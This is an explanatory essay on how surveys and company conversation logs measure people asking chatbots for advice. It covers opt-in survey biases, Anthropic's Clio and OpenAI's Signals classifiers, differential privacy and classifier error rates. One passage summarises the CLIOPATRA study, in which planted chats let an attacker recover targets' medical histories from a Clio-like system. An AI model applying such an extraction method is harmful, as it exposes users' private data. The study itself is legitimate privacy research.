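A percentage can mislead readers most when it is reported without saying whom it describes. River Journal's *Why Millions of Americans Are Turning to AI for Mental Health Support* opens by suggesting that ChatGPT may be the largest mental health provider in the United States. It supports this with a survey by Sentio University, which trains therapists, that found 48.7% used chatbots for therapeutic support. That is 48.7% of people who have an ongoing mental health condition and already use chatbots. Nobody can convert it into a number of patients without knowing how many Americans fit that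 description. The article also cites a survey by Cognitive FX, which runs a brain-injury clinic, of 400 people who already used chatbots for mental health support. Their answers can help explain why people do this, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

Companies with something to sell can use the same methods and have more reason to. Intuit Credit Karma's narrow base and Merck Manuals' broad category both raised the figures, even if respondents answered accurately. Sponsors also decide whether to publish, and a company that found that hardly anyone asks AI about money would have little reason to publicize the result. Published commercial figures are therefore likely to be too high on average, even if each one is honest.

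### People who say yes to everything

Some people who take surveys for money click through without reading. Many of them choose "yes", perhaps because they have learned that a "no" can end the survey before they get paid.

Pew Research Center has tested opt-in samples for false answers. In 2022 it asked members of an opt-in panel whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear-powered submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share is essentially zero. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed. Pew's explanation is that some respondents give false ages as well as false answers, so errors are concentrated among people recorded as young adults.

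False yeses distort estimates of rare behaviours most. Suppose that 3% of respondents say yes to everything and everyone else tells the truth. If 0.5% of people really do something, the survey result will be 3% plus 0.5% of the remaining 97%, or about 3.5%. That is about seven times the true figure, and about six in seven of the people who said yes don't do it. If 30% really do something, the same respondents raise the result only to about 32%.

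A few insincere respondents would make little difference to an opt-in figure of 30% for asking chatbots about health, but they could seriously distort figures for the most worrying behaviours. In the Elon poll, 9% of companion users had used AI for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of adults who use the internet. AISI's figure of 4% for daily emotional use is also small enough for false answers to matter. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, and both organisations may have removed careless respondents. But without a check of this kind, a reader can't tell whether a behaviour is rare but real or a few people falsely answered yes. The problem is worst for young adults, the group in which every survey finds the most use of chatbots for emotional support.

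### Answers written by AI

Survey-takers can now also ask a chatbot to answer for them. To measure how often this happens, Sehgal and colleagues compared people's ChatGPT histories with the times they were working on Prolific studies. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

Of 4,600 people who answered the screening questions, 2,884 were established weekly ChatGPT users, 767 donated their chat histories, 425 later shared their Prolific records, and only the 408 with usable records were included in the comparison. The 767 had donated their chats for an unrelated study, so anyone who used ChatGPT to answer surveys had less reason to withhold them. The 342 who did not share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as the 425 who did.

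ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Most people (68%) had used it for at least one, but the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the cases, and the rate did not rise in more than three years. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because about three quarters of the 408 also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the comparison was a regular ChatGPT user.

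Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific members. Of those asked directly, 11% admitted to having ever used AI for a study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them, so nobody could tell whether they had admitted it. That method gave 14%, which is not clearly different. But if 63% of members use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, at least 40% of members have done so. The comparison is rough because the 408 had taken a great many studies, but it suggests that many people had forgotten, or did not think that asking ChatGPT one question counted.

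Apparent AI use among survey participants differs widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using AI, while 38.8% of those on Mechanical Turk did. Xu and Malkin also recorded copying and pasting. In the basic version of the survey, they used these records and the admissions to flag 8% of participants on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

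The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were also more likely to say they had flown a drone. Either a chatbot chose that answer or the participants were clicking carelessly, and both would produce too many yeses to a question about what people have "ever" done. A Mechanical Turk survey about how many people ask chatbots for advice would therefore be close to worthless.

Software agents can also fill in surveys with no person involved. Xu and Malkin saw none among their participants, and the agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues in which such agents made up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. For now, on the better platforms, AI-written answers are a much smaller problem than the excess of chatbot users among respondents. That could change quickly,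 because Prolific members were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that researchers accepted or rejected, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI.

Some researchers and companies replace respondents with AI on purpose. The results so far are poor for this subject. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found that simulated respondents missed the results of a real Korean media survey by 14 to 19 points on average and overstated the use of generative AI.

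### What opt-in surveys are good for

Random panels cost much more than opt-in panels, as *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) notes, but they give better data and keep out bots and fake respondents. Opt-in panels are good enough for many purposes, and for some they are the only practical method.

Opt-in surveys are most clearly useful for studying small groups. Pew found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. To interview 1,000 such people, a pollster with a random sample would have to contact about 25,000 adults, five times as many as Pew interviewed in February. YouGov found 1,000 companion users for Elon's survey in five days. Even if the 27% figure is too broad to be useful, Elon could ask them why they use AI, what they tell it and whether it agrees with them too much, and those answers would have been very hard to collect any other way.

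Opt-in samples also suit experiments. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and compared the groups. Keen AI users were presumably spread evenly across the groups, so they can't explain a difference in the results, although people who avoid AI might have reacted differently. The 33% doesn't come from a comparison of this kind, so having too many keen AI users in the sample could distort it.

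### Checking a published figure

The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose how they conducted a poll, including the sponsor, the wording, the dates and the method of recruitment. The British Polling Council has similar rules and makes its members publish full tables of results. A reader can turn these rules into a few questions:

- Who paid for the survey, and do they gain from a high or a low number?
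- How did respondents get into the sample? "Nationally representative" describes the quotas or weights and doesn't answer this.
- What was the exact question, and what other answers could people choose?
- Which group is the percentage a share of, and how many people in that group answered?
- Does the figure cover the past week, the past year or a whole lifetime?
- Which traits did the pollster use for weighting, and was internet use among them?
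- How did the pollster remove careless, false or AI-written answers?
- What share of the sample uses chatbots at all? No polling body requires this one, but if the answer is 93% in a country where other surveys find about 58%, any figure for all adults is probably too high.

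## How do companies count advice conversations without people reading them?

To measure what share of their chats are requests for advice, Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to go through millions of conversations and keep the chats away from their researchers. Anthropic built its system, Clio, to find categories in the conversations themselves, while OpenAI sorts messages into categories it wrote in advance.

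### Clio: summarize, group, discard

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose its random sample includes the conversation in which Maria, the runner, asked, "Should I keep training on this knee?"

1. A small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so it might write that the user wants to know whether to keep running with a sore knee.
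2. A second program converts that summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means puts conversations with similar numbers into the same cluster. Maria's might join other questions about sports injuries.
4. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
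6. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio also arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts see only their titles, descriptions and sizes. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

This design is good at finding uses nobody thought to look for, but poor at counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and that a run can split one topic among several. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude conversations cover more than one topic. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends having the model choose from fixed answers and tallying the results.

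Anthropic got its 6% figure for personal guidance from a classifier of this kind, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the conversations. So the two companies' methods for counting advice are more alike than their original designs were.

### OpenAI: a fixed list of topics

OpenAI publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals, and *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers July 2024 to September 2026. *Download data and methodology* explains how OpenAI produced the first release. One language model removes names and other identifying details from each message, and the system separates the message from the user's account. Another model, gpt-5-mini, then reads the message and up to ten earlier ones, each truncated to 5,000 characters, and assigns the message one of 24 topics.

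OpenAI has published the full instructions for this step. Maria's question belongs under "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", which includes "How to do my eyebrows" as an example. "What causes knee pain in runners?" would probably go there too, because the category covers both advice and information. A question about whether to quit a job has no obvious category. "Relationships and personal reflection" includes "Im so happy about my promotion!", which doesn't ask for anything. Adding up topics therefore can't give the share of messages that seek advice.

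The first release of Signals was even less detailed because OpenAI merged the 24 topics into seven, combining relationships with small talk and role-play, and health with tutoring. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from it whether the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection had grown from 1.9%.

### What "privacy-preserving" covers

Both companies call their methods privacy-preserving. At Anthropic, this means people who use Clio for research see descriptions of groups of conversations, never the conversations themselves. At OpenAI, it means the researchers saw only labels and totals. When Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to people's jobs, they also published nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users.

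Employees may still read some chats, even when software does the counting. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries. The company also runs a version of Clio for catching misuse, which has no minimum cluster size and can link results to individual accounts. A small number of authorized staff can then open conversations that appear to break the rules. OpenAI says that researchers did not read messages "in this study", which doesn't rule out other staff reading them for other purposes.

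Differential privacy is a stronger protection because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A published table is differentially private if it would look almost the same whether or not any one record were in the data. To achieve this, the publisher adds a random amount to each count. If 1,900 messages in a sample were about health, the published share might reflect a count of 1,907. Someone who already knew who sent 1,899 of them could not tell from the published share whether a particular person sent the last one.

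OpenAI adds this kind of noise to the Signals figures. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, with lower values giving stronger protection. OpenAI uses an epsilon of 2, so including a given message can make any published result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely (apart from a tiny probability that the guarantee fails). Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular message was in the data could raise that estimate to about 7% at most after seeing the result. By OpenAI's formula, the noise typically changes a count by a couple of dozen messages at most, less than the random sampling error in a count of 1,900.

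OpenAI's methodology page describes the protection as covering any single individual, but the formal guarantee covers only a single message. The guarantee is much weaker for someone who sent 200 messages about a divorce, although in practice a random sample of 100,000 messages a month is unlikely to include more than one of that person's messages.

Clio has no such guarantee, because it produces written descriptions, and adding noise to a sentence is much harder than adding it to a count. Tamkin and colleagues instead measured how much private information remained after each step. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

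A system like this can have a formal privacy guarantee. In *Urania* (2025), a language model extracts keywords from the chats, and differentially private methods then group the chats and decide which keywords are common enough to release. The guarantee holds even if the language model includes something private in the keywords.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an attacker could extract private details from Clio. They ran a copy of the system on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who planted chats and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could recover the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analyzed more of them.

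Anthropic had commissioned its own test from privacy researchers at Imperial College London. They spent two weeks trying to identify people from clusters Anthropic was about to publish, but identified no one. The clusters were already finished, though, so the Imperial team could not have planted any chats. Anthropic considers planting impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know what question a study was meant to answer or when it was collecting data, and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge number to be included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside research partners, or people who know them, could know both the question and the timing.

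The attack shows that several imperfect filters can all fail at once, so a count with calibrated noise is safer to publish than a written description. Nobody has shown that Clio revealed a real user's details.

### How good are the labels?

To test a classifier, researchers have people label some of the same conversations and compare the results. When a category is rare, agreement can be high by chance alone. Suppose two people read the same 100 chats and each marks ten as requests for advice. They mark five of the same chats and both leave 85 unmarked, so they agree on 90. If each had marked ten chats at random, they would have agreed on about 82.

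Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly describe values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task in each of 300 conversations. They agreed on 62% of the labels, but their kappa was only 0.25 because they would have agreed on about half by chance.

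The companies also limit which conversations people may read for these tests. OpenAI used WildChat, the public collection of chats, because those users had agreed to share their conversations. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the people labeling them often disagreed. If 1.9% of those conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, as in ChatGPT's logs, the test would have included about three of them, which is too few to show how reliably a classifier recognizes that subject.

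A separate study, *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), used a classifier to sort chats from users in those countries into OpenAI's categories of asking, doing and expressing. The classifier was fairly reliable for asking and doing but much less so for expressing, which covers messages that neither ask for information nor request a task. It found 78% of the conversations that people had labeled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it labeled that way belonged there. It therefore counted more than twice as many expressing conversations as people did (0.78 / 0.35 = 2.2).

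Other researchers sometimes rely on the original tests. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused OpenAI's instructions without checking them again, because the earlier work had already validated them. But a classifier that works on one set of chats can do worse on another, so it needs to be tested again for each new set of users.

Anthropic's published tests of Clio are larger, and its staff read real Claude conversations for some of them.

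| What Tamkin and colleagues tested | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 random conversations | 93% |
| Summaries | 100 conversations that safety software had flagged | 98% |
| Assignment to clusters | 5,904 assignments | About 97% |
| Recovering known topics | 19,476 ordinary conversations written by Claude | 94% |
| Recovering known topics | 19,488 conversations on harmful subjects written by Claude | 84% |

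Summaries failed mostly in long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the requests. If someone asked about a breakup in the middle of a long coding session, the summary might not mention it. The 94% figure comes from conversations that Claude wrote to fit a given topic, and real ones are probably harder to sort.

None of these results shows how accurate the 6% is. Anthropic writes in its appendix that they apply to the topic of a conversation and that nobody should cite them for judgments about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, so they can't support Anthropic's sycophancy rates. Whether someone wants advice is also a question of intent rather than topic. For the guidance study, Anthropic checked a small number of the model's judgments on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. The main post gives no error rate, and people who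 press that button may not have typical conversations.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model agreed with one of two human reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. Some messages are ambiguous no matter how good the model is.

### Correcting for mistakes

A classifier makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. The share it reports includes the true cases it caught and the non-cases it wrongly let in:

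measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The error rates in the following examples are illustrative and don't describe either company's classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 6% of conversations as requests for personal guidance, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true share is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.78, or about 5.1%. In 10,000 conversations, the classifier would catch about 410 of 513 real requests and wrongly include about 190 others. The missed requests partly offset the wrongly included ones, so the 6% figure is fairly close to the true share.

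Now suppose a classifier for something rare and serious, such as talk of suicide, flags 0.15% of conversations. Sensitivity is still 80%, but specificity rises to 99.9%. The true share is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 / 0.799, or about 0.06%. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag 150, of which about 100 would be false alarms, and it would miss about 13 real cases. The reported share is more than twice the true one, even though the classifier wrongly flags only about 1 in 1,000 of the conversations that don't belong in the category.

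The second estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in specificity. At a specificity of 99.95%, the true share would be about 0.13%, and at 99.85% it would be zero. In the first example, changing specificity by the same 0.05 percentage points would move the 5.1% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Measuring specificity this precisely requires reading many conversations. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no false alarms in a sample of non-cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. For 149 conversations, that is 2%, so false alarms could make up a third of a reported 6% and all of a reported 0.15%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-cases with no false alarms.

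Company figures are therefore least certain for the rarest and most serious categories, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about. A company can remove many false alarms by having trained staff read every conversation the classifier flags. But this doesn't find the cases the classifier missed, and it means people read some of the most private conversations in the log.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

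Outsiders can read OpenAI's classifier instructions and Clio's prompts and run them on public chats, but not on the conversations behind the published figures. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Clio partly because other companies' comparable systems lacked the documentation needed for an attack.

Instructions that work on one set of chats can fail on another. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use its data. The teams tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. It says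 such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

The way a company draws its sample can also change the answer. Suppose a log contains nine conversations of one message each and one conversation of 41 messages about a failing marriage. The marriage conversation makes up 10% of conversations but 82% of messages. For their 2025 paper, Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then took one message from each, which would give a figure near 10%. For Signals, OpenAI picked messages at random, which would give a figure near 82%. OpenAI acknowledges that this change in sampling affected some of the shares it reports. Anthropic's guidance study started with a million conversations and filtered them "for unique users". If that means one conversation per user, someone with 300 conversations counts the same as someone with three.

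OpenAI's sample leaves out people who give their age as under 18, people who have opted out of letting it train models on their chats, banned and deactivated accounts, and deleted conversations. Someone who has asked about an affair or an abortion has more reason than most to delete the conversation or opt out, so these exclusions probably make sensitive subjects look rarer than they are. Only OpenAI could say by how much. Some of the exclusions have good reasons, since people understandably expect deleted chats to stay private.

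Outsiders also can't tell which analyses a company ran and did not publish. Anthropic says its teams rewrite their questions many times over several weeks to make the results more accurate. Each version could give a somewhat different percentage, and readers normally see only the last one. A company might also drop an embarrassing result. Chatterji and colleagues offer their analysis code on request, which lets others check the calculations but not the labels or the choice of what to study.

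Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the conversations private. Users share sensitive personal and business information, human reviewers may find the material distressing, and there are far too many conversations to read. Competitors could also learn about a company's customers from usage data. The privacy argument is strong, given that about one in ten raw conversations contained identifying details. But reviewers could still check a random sample of a few thousand conversations, and withholding data from competitors protects the company rather than its users.

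In the pilot, each of the three outside teams chose its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings. It withheld or edited descriptions covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, and published the remaining results. The researchers saw only clusters and totals, so they could not measure how often Claude mislabeled conversations. Anthropic found the process slow and labor-intensive, and in August 2026 it was still working out whether it could run more studies this way.

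## What do company logs show, and why are their shares smaller than the surveys'?

Suppose Maria, the runner, has 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month. In one she asks whether to keep training on her sore knee, and the other 19 are about recipes, emails and a spreadsheet. A survey would count her as someone who asks for health advice, but the company's log would show that 5% of her conversations were about health. If every user behaved like her, the survey would accurately report that 100% of users ask for health advice, and the log would accurately show that 5% of conversations are about it.

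This is the main reason logs show smaller shares than surveys. Definitions also matter, because some companies count only requests for a decision, while a survey respondent may count looking up a symptom as seeking advice.

### How much of ChatGPT's "practical guidance" is personal advice

Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 by topic. OpenAI's announcement of the study gives 1.5 million, but random error is tiny with either number. They classed 28.3% of all messages as practical guidance, and more than a third of those were tutoring (10.2% of all messages). The category also includes how-to instructions and ideas for creative projects, such as party themes.

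Two narrower topics come closer to personal advice. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Their 7.6% total isn't the share of messages that seek personal advice, because OpenAI's topics don't separate advice from other messages.

All of these are shares of consumer use. The sample left out Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, as Orland reported in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025). OpenAI's later releases have similar exclusions, and the company acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that they understate use at work and in education. Adding those accounts would probably lower personal advice's share of the total without reducing the amount people ask for.

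The overall pattern of use has changed little since. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of messages in the OpenAI Signals data that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* uses for comparison. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still lists it among the leading uses, along with writing and looking for information. The share of messages in which people express something without asking for information or a task did grow, from 13.8% in the 2025 paper to 18.1% in Signals. Some of that increase may come from OpenAI's switch to sampling messages rather than conversations.

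Advice's share of conversations can also change when people ask for advice as often as before. Making and analyzing images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. If Maria starts making 20 pictures a month and still asks one question about her knee, advice falls from 5% of her conversations to 2.5%.

### Guidance and emotional support

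Anthropic classed 37,657 of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, or 6%, as personal guidance, which it limits to people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations (about 1.6% of all conversations), careers 26% (1.5%), relationships 12% (0.7%) and personal finance 11% (0.6%). The rest concerned personal development, parenting, law, ethics and spirituality, apart from about 2% that fit none of the nine subjects.

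Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites. This is a minimum, because people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot who else they've asked.

A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) had put "affective" conversations at 2.9% of the total, half the later figure. Anthropic defined these as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs. It took about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, removed requests to write things such as stories and blog posts, and searched the rest for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play.

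The two studies counted different things, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% doesn't show that requests for guidance doubled. A question about how to pay off a credit card counts only as guidance, and a lonely person's chat about their day counts only as affective. The two groups still overlap a good deal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that most conversations in every category except sexual role-play also involved interpersonal advice.

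Microsoft's reports on its chatbot, Copilot, are harder to compare with these because the main one gives ranks instead of percentages. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, leaving out business and education accounts. It labeled each conversation by topic and, separately, by intent. Advice was the second most common intent, after searching for information. Health and fitness was the third most common topic overall, and on phones it was the most common at every hour of the day and in every month.

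A rank doesn't show what share of conversations were requests for advice, since second place could mean 30% or 12%. Ranks also depend on how a company defines its categories. Microsoft separates programming from technology but puts fitness and medical concerns together, which helps health rank highly. Its advice category includes feedback and brainstorming, so a request for bakery names would probably count. Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret the growth in advice conversations as a sign that users increasingly trust Copilot, but the data show only that people asked for advice.

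### One question under five definitions

Suppose Maria's half marathon falls on the day of her cousin's wedding, and she writes to a chatbot, "My cousin will be hurt if I miss her wedding for the race. What should I do?" Her message would most naturally fall into the following categories under the published definitions.

| Scheme | Category for Maria's message | Size of that category |
|---|---|---|
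| OpenAI, by topic | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Affective, as interpersonal advice | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance, about relationships | 6% of conversations |
| OpenAI, by intent | Asking | About half of messages |
| Microsoft, by intent | Feedback or advice | Second most common of 11 intents |

A journalist looking for the share of chatbot use that resembles Maria's question could report either 1.9% or about 50% from the same company's study of one product. Anthropic's two definitions produce shares that differ by a factor of two. Maria's earlier question about her knee would count as guidance in Anthropic's 2026 study but probably not as affective in its 2025 study, which excluded sports coaching and requests for medical information.

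The companies' figures are much closer when their definitions are more alike. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and affective conversations, a similar category, made up 2.9% of conversations with Claude.

Health figures can be compared too. For *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analyzed more than half a million health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. In nearly one in five, people described their own symptoms, asked about their own test results or wanted help managing their own condition. If the same is true of ChatGPT, where 5.7% of messages are about health, then about 1.1% of all its messages are personal in this sense. Anthropic's figure for health guidance is 1.6% of conversations, so the two companies' figures are much closer once the definitions are roughly aligned.

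This is only a rough comparison. Tolmachev and colleagues point out that many questions phrased in general terms probably come from people worried about their own health, so one in five may be too low. About one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and managing conditions were on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an aging parent, and a company has to decide whether to count those as personal. A proper test would run one classifier on both companies' logs.

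The share also depends on whose conversations are in the log. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* applied OpenAI's topics to Australian conversations in the public WildChat collection and put practical guidance at 14.7%, about half its share in Signals. But that difference is much smaller than the one between 1.9% and 50%.

### From conversations to people

Comparing a log with a survey requires converting a share of conversations into a share of people. The simplest method treats each conversation as an independent draw, here with a 6% chance of being a request for guidance. On that basis, someone with 20 conversations a month has a 71% chance of asking for guidance at least once, and someone with ten has a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If half of adults use chatbots and each has ten conversations a month, a 6% share of conversations is compatible with about 23% of all adults asking for guidance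 in a given month (0.5 × 46%).

The 23% is close to Pew's 20% for medical advice, but it covers guidance on any subject within one month, while Pew asked about one subject with no time limit. The calculation behind the 23% also depends on three assumptions, all at least partly wrong.

The 23% estimate for all adults assumes that everyone uses chatbots equally often, but real use is very uneven. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people, who had an average of 162 conversations each. The median was 60, and the middle half of users ranged from 15 to 193. Suppose monthly use is roughly as uneven, and four equal groups of users have 1, 2, 7 and 30 conversations a month. The average is still ten, but the chances of asking at least once are 6%, 12%, 35% and 84%, which average 34% instead of 46%. That lowers the estimate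 for all adults from 23% to 17%.

Uneven use always pushes the result down, because each extra conversation adds less to a person's chance of asking. The first ten conversations add 46 percentage points to that chance, and the next ten add only 25. Most of a heavy user's conversations therefore don't increase the number of people who have asked. Monthly use may be less uneven than these histories suggest, since some of the 1,252 people had probably joined ChatGPT much earlier than others.

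The calculation also assumes independence, so every conversation has the same 6% chance of being a request for guidance, regardless of who is typing or what they asked the day before. But some people never ask a chatbot about their lives, and someone going through a divorce may ask every night for a month. The table shows how the result changes if only some users ask for guidance. In every row, users have ten conversations a month and 6% of all conversations seek guidance.

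| Who asks for guidance | Users who ask at least once a month | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| All users, in 6% of their conversations | 46% | 23% |
| Half of users, in 12% of their conversations | 36% | 18% |
| A fifth of users, in 30% of their conversations | 19% | 10% |
| A tenth of users, in 60% of their conversations | 10% | 5% |

Finally, the calculation uses Claude to represent every chatbot. According to Anthropic, most conversations with Claude in 2025 were about work, while more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were not. The share of requests for guidance may therefore be higher than 6% on ChatGPT, which would raise the estimate.

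The number of conversations also changes as people get used to a chatbot. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. If conversations grow at the same rate, someone who starts with ten a month will have 15, and their chance of asking for guidance at least once a month will rise from 46% to 60%. A survey would then find more people asking for advice, while the share of conversations in the log would still be 6%.

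Pew found that 42% of chatbot users use chatbots for medical advice, while health guidance makes up about 1.6% of Claude conversations. Both figures could be true of the same population if the 42% ask about their health in roughly 3.8% of their conversations (1.6 / 42), or one in 26. Someone who has ten conversations a month would then ask a health question every two or three months, which seems plausible.

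The same method works for emotional support. Pew found that 20% of chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. If these users account for all of the 2.9% of Claude conversations that Anthropic called affective, about one in seven of their conversations is affective. The surveys and logs therefore disagree much less than their headline figures suggest. This calculation still uses Claude to represent other chatbots and assumes that people who ask for support or advice use chatbots about as much as everyone else, but it doesn't require independence.

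### Checking the conversion against real users

OpenAI has published both the share of messages and the share of users for a few subjects, and these figures show how poorly the first predicts the second. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care and that one in four weekly users sends such a message in a given week. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both shares for three signs of distress.

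In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users sent more than 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The table compares OpenAI's user shares with the shares expected if everyone sent 26 messages a week and each message's topic were drawn independently.

| Subject | Share of messages | Expected share of weekly users | Share OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | More than 5% | 74% | 25% |
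| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 1.3% | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

The simple method gives results three to nine times too high. The suicide row exaggerates this error because OpenAI's share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while its share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. The health row has no such mismatch, but the method still predicts three quarters of users when the real figure is one quarter.

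Part of the explanation is that people often send several messages about the same problem. If 5% of the average user's 26 weekly messages are about health care, that is 1.3 messages a week. But only a quarter of users send any, so those who do must send about five each. Someone with a rash might describe it, answer a question about it, ask about a cream and then ask whether the cream is safe for children, which is four messages for one reason to consult a chatbot. Counting conversations instead of messages corrects for this, so the estimate of 23% above is probably not three times too high.

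The rest of the gap comes from differences between people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2025 sample contained no more than 1.15 affective conversations per user in any category, but this doesn't rule out heavy users, because a random sample of a large log catches only a few of each person's conversations. If it includes one conversation in 20, someone who had 20 affective conversations will appear in it about once. Anthropic did not study individual users and cautions that heavy users may exist.

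OpenAI's usage data also give a rough way to convert shares of messages into shares of users. In the four rows of the table, the share of weekly users is three to seven times the share of messages. If that holds for relationships and personal reflection, 1.9% of messages would correspond to 6% to 13% of users in a week. Pew's figure for chatbot users who turn to them for emotional support or advice is higher, at 20%, as expected for a figure with no time limit.

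The health figures match less closely. If every American who uses a chatbot did so weekly, and a quarter of them asked about health each week, about 13% of adults would be asking about health weekly. But KFF found that 20% use AI for health information at least weekly. KFF's question also covered AI tools other than chatbots, and Americans may ask about health more than ChatGPT users elsewhere do. Some respondents may also overestimate how often they ask.

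In the same report, OpenAI cites its own survey, in which three in five US adults said they had used AI tools for health in the past three months. That is nearly twice KFF's figure for a whole year and more than the 51% of adults who told Pew they use chatbots at all, so OpenAI's logs are better evidence here than its survey.

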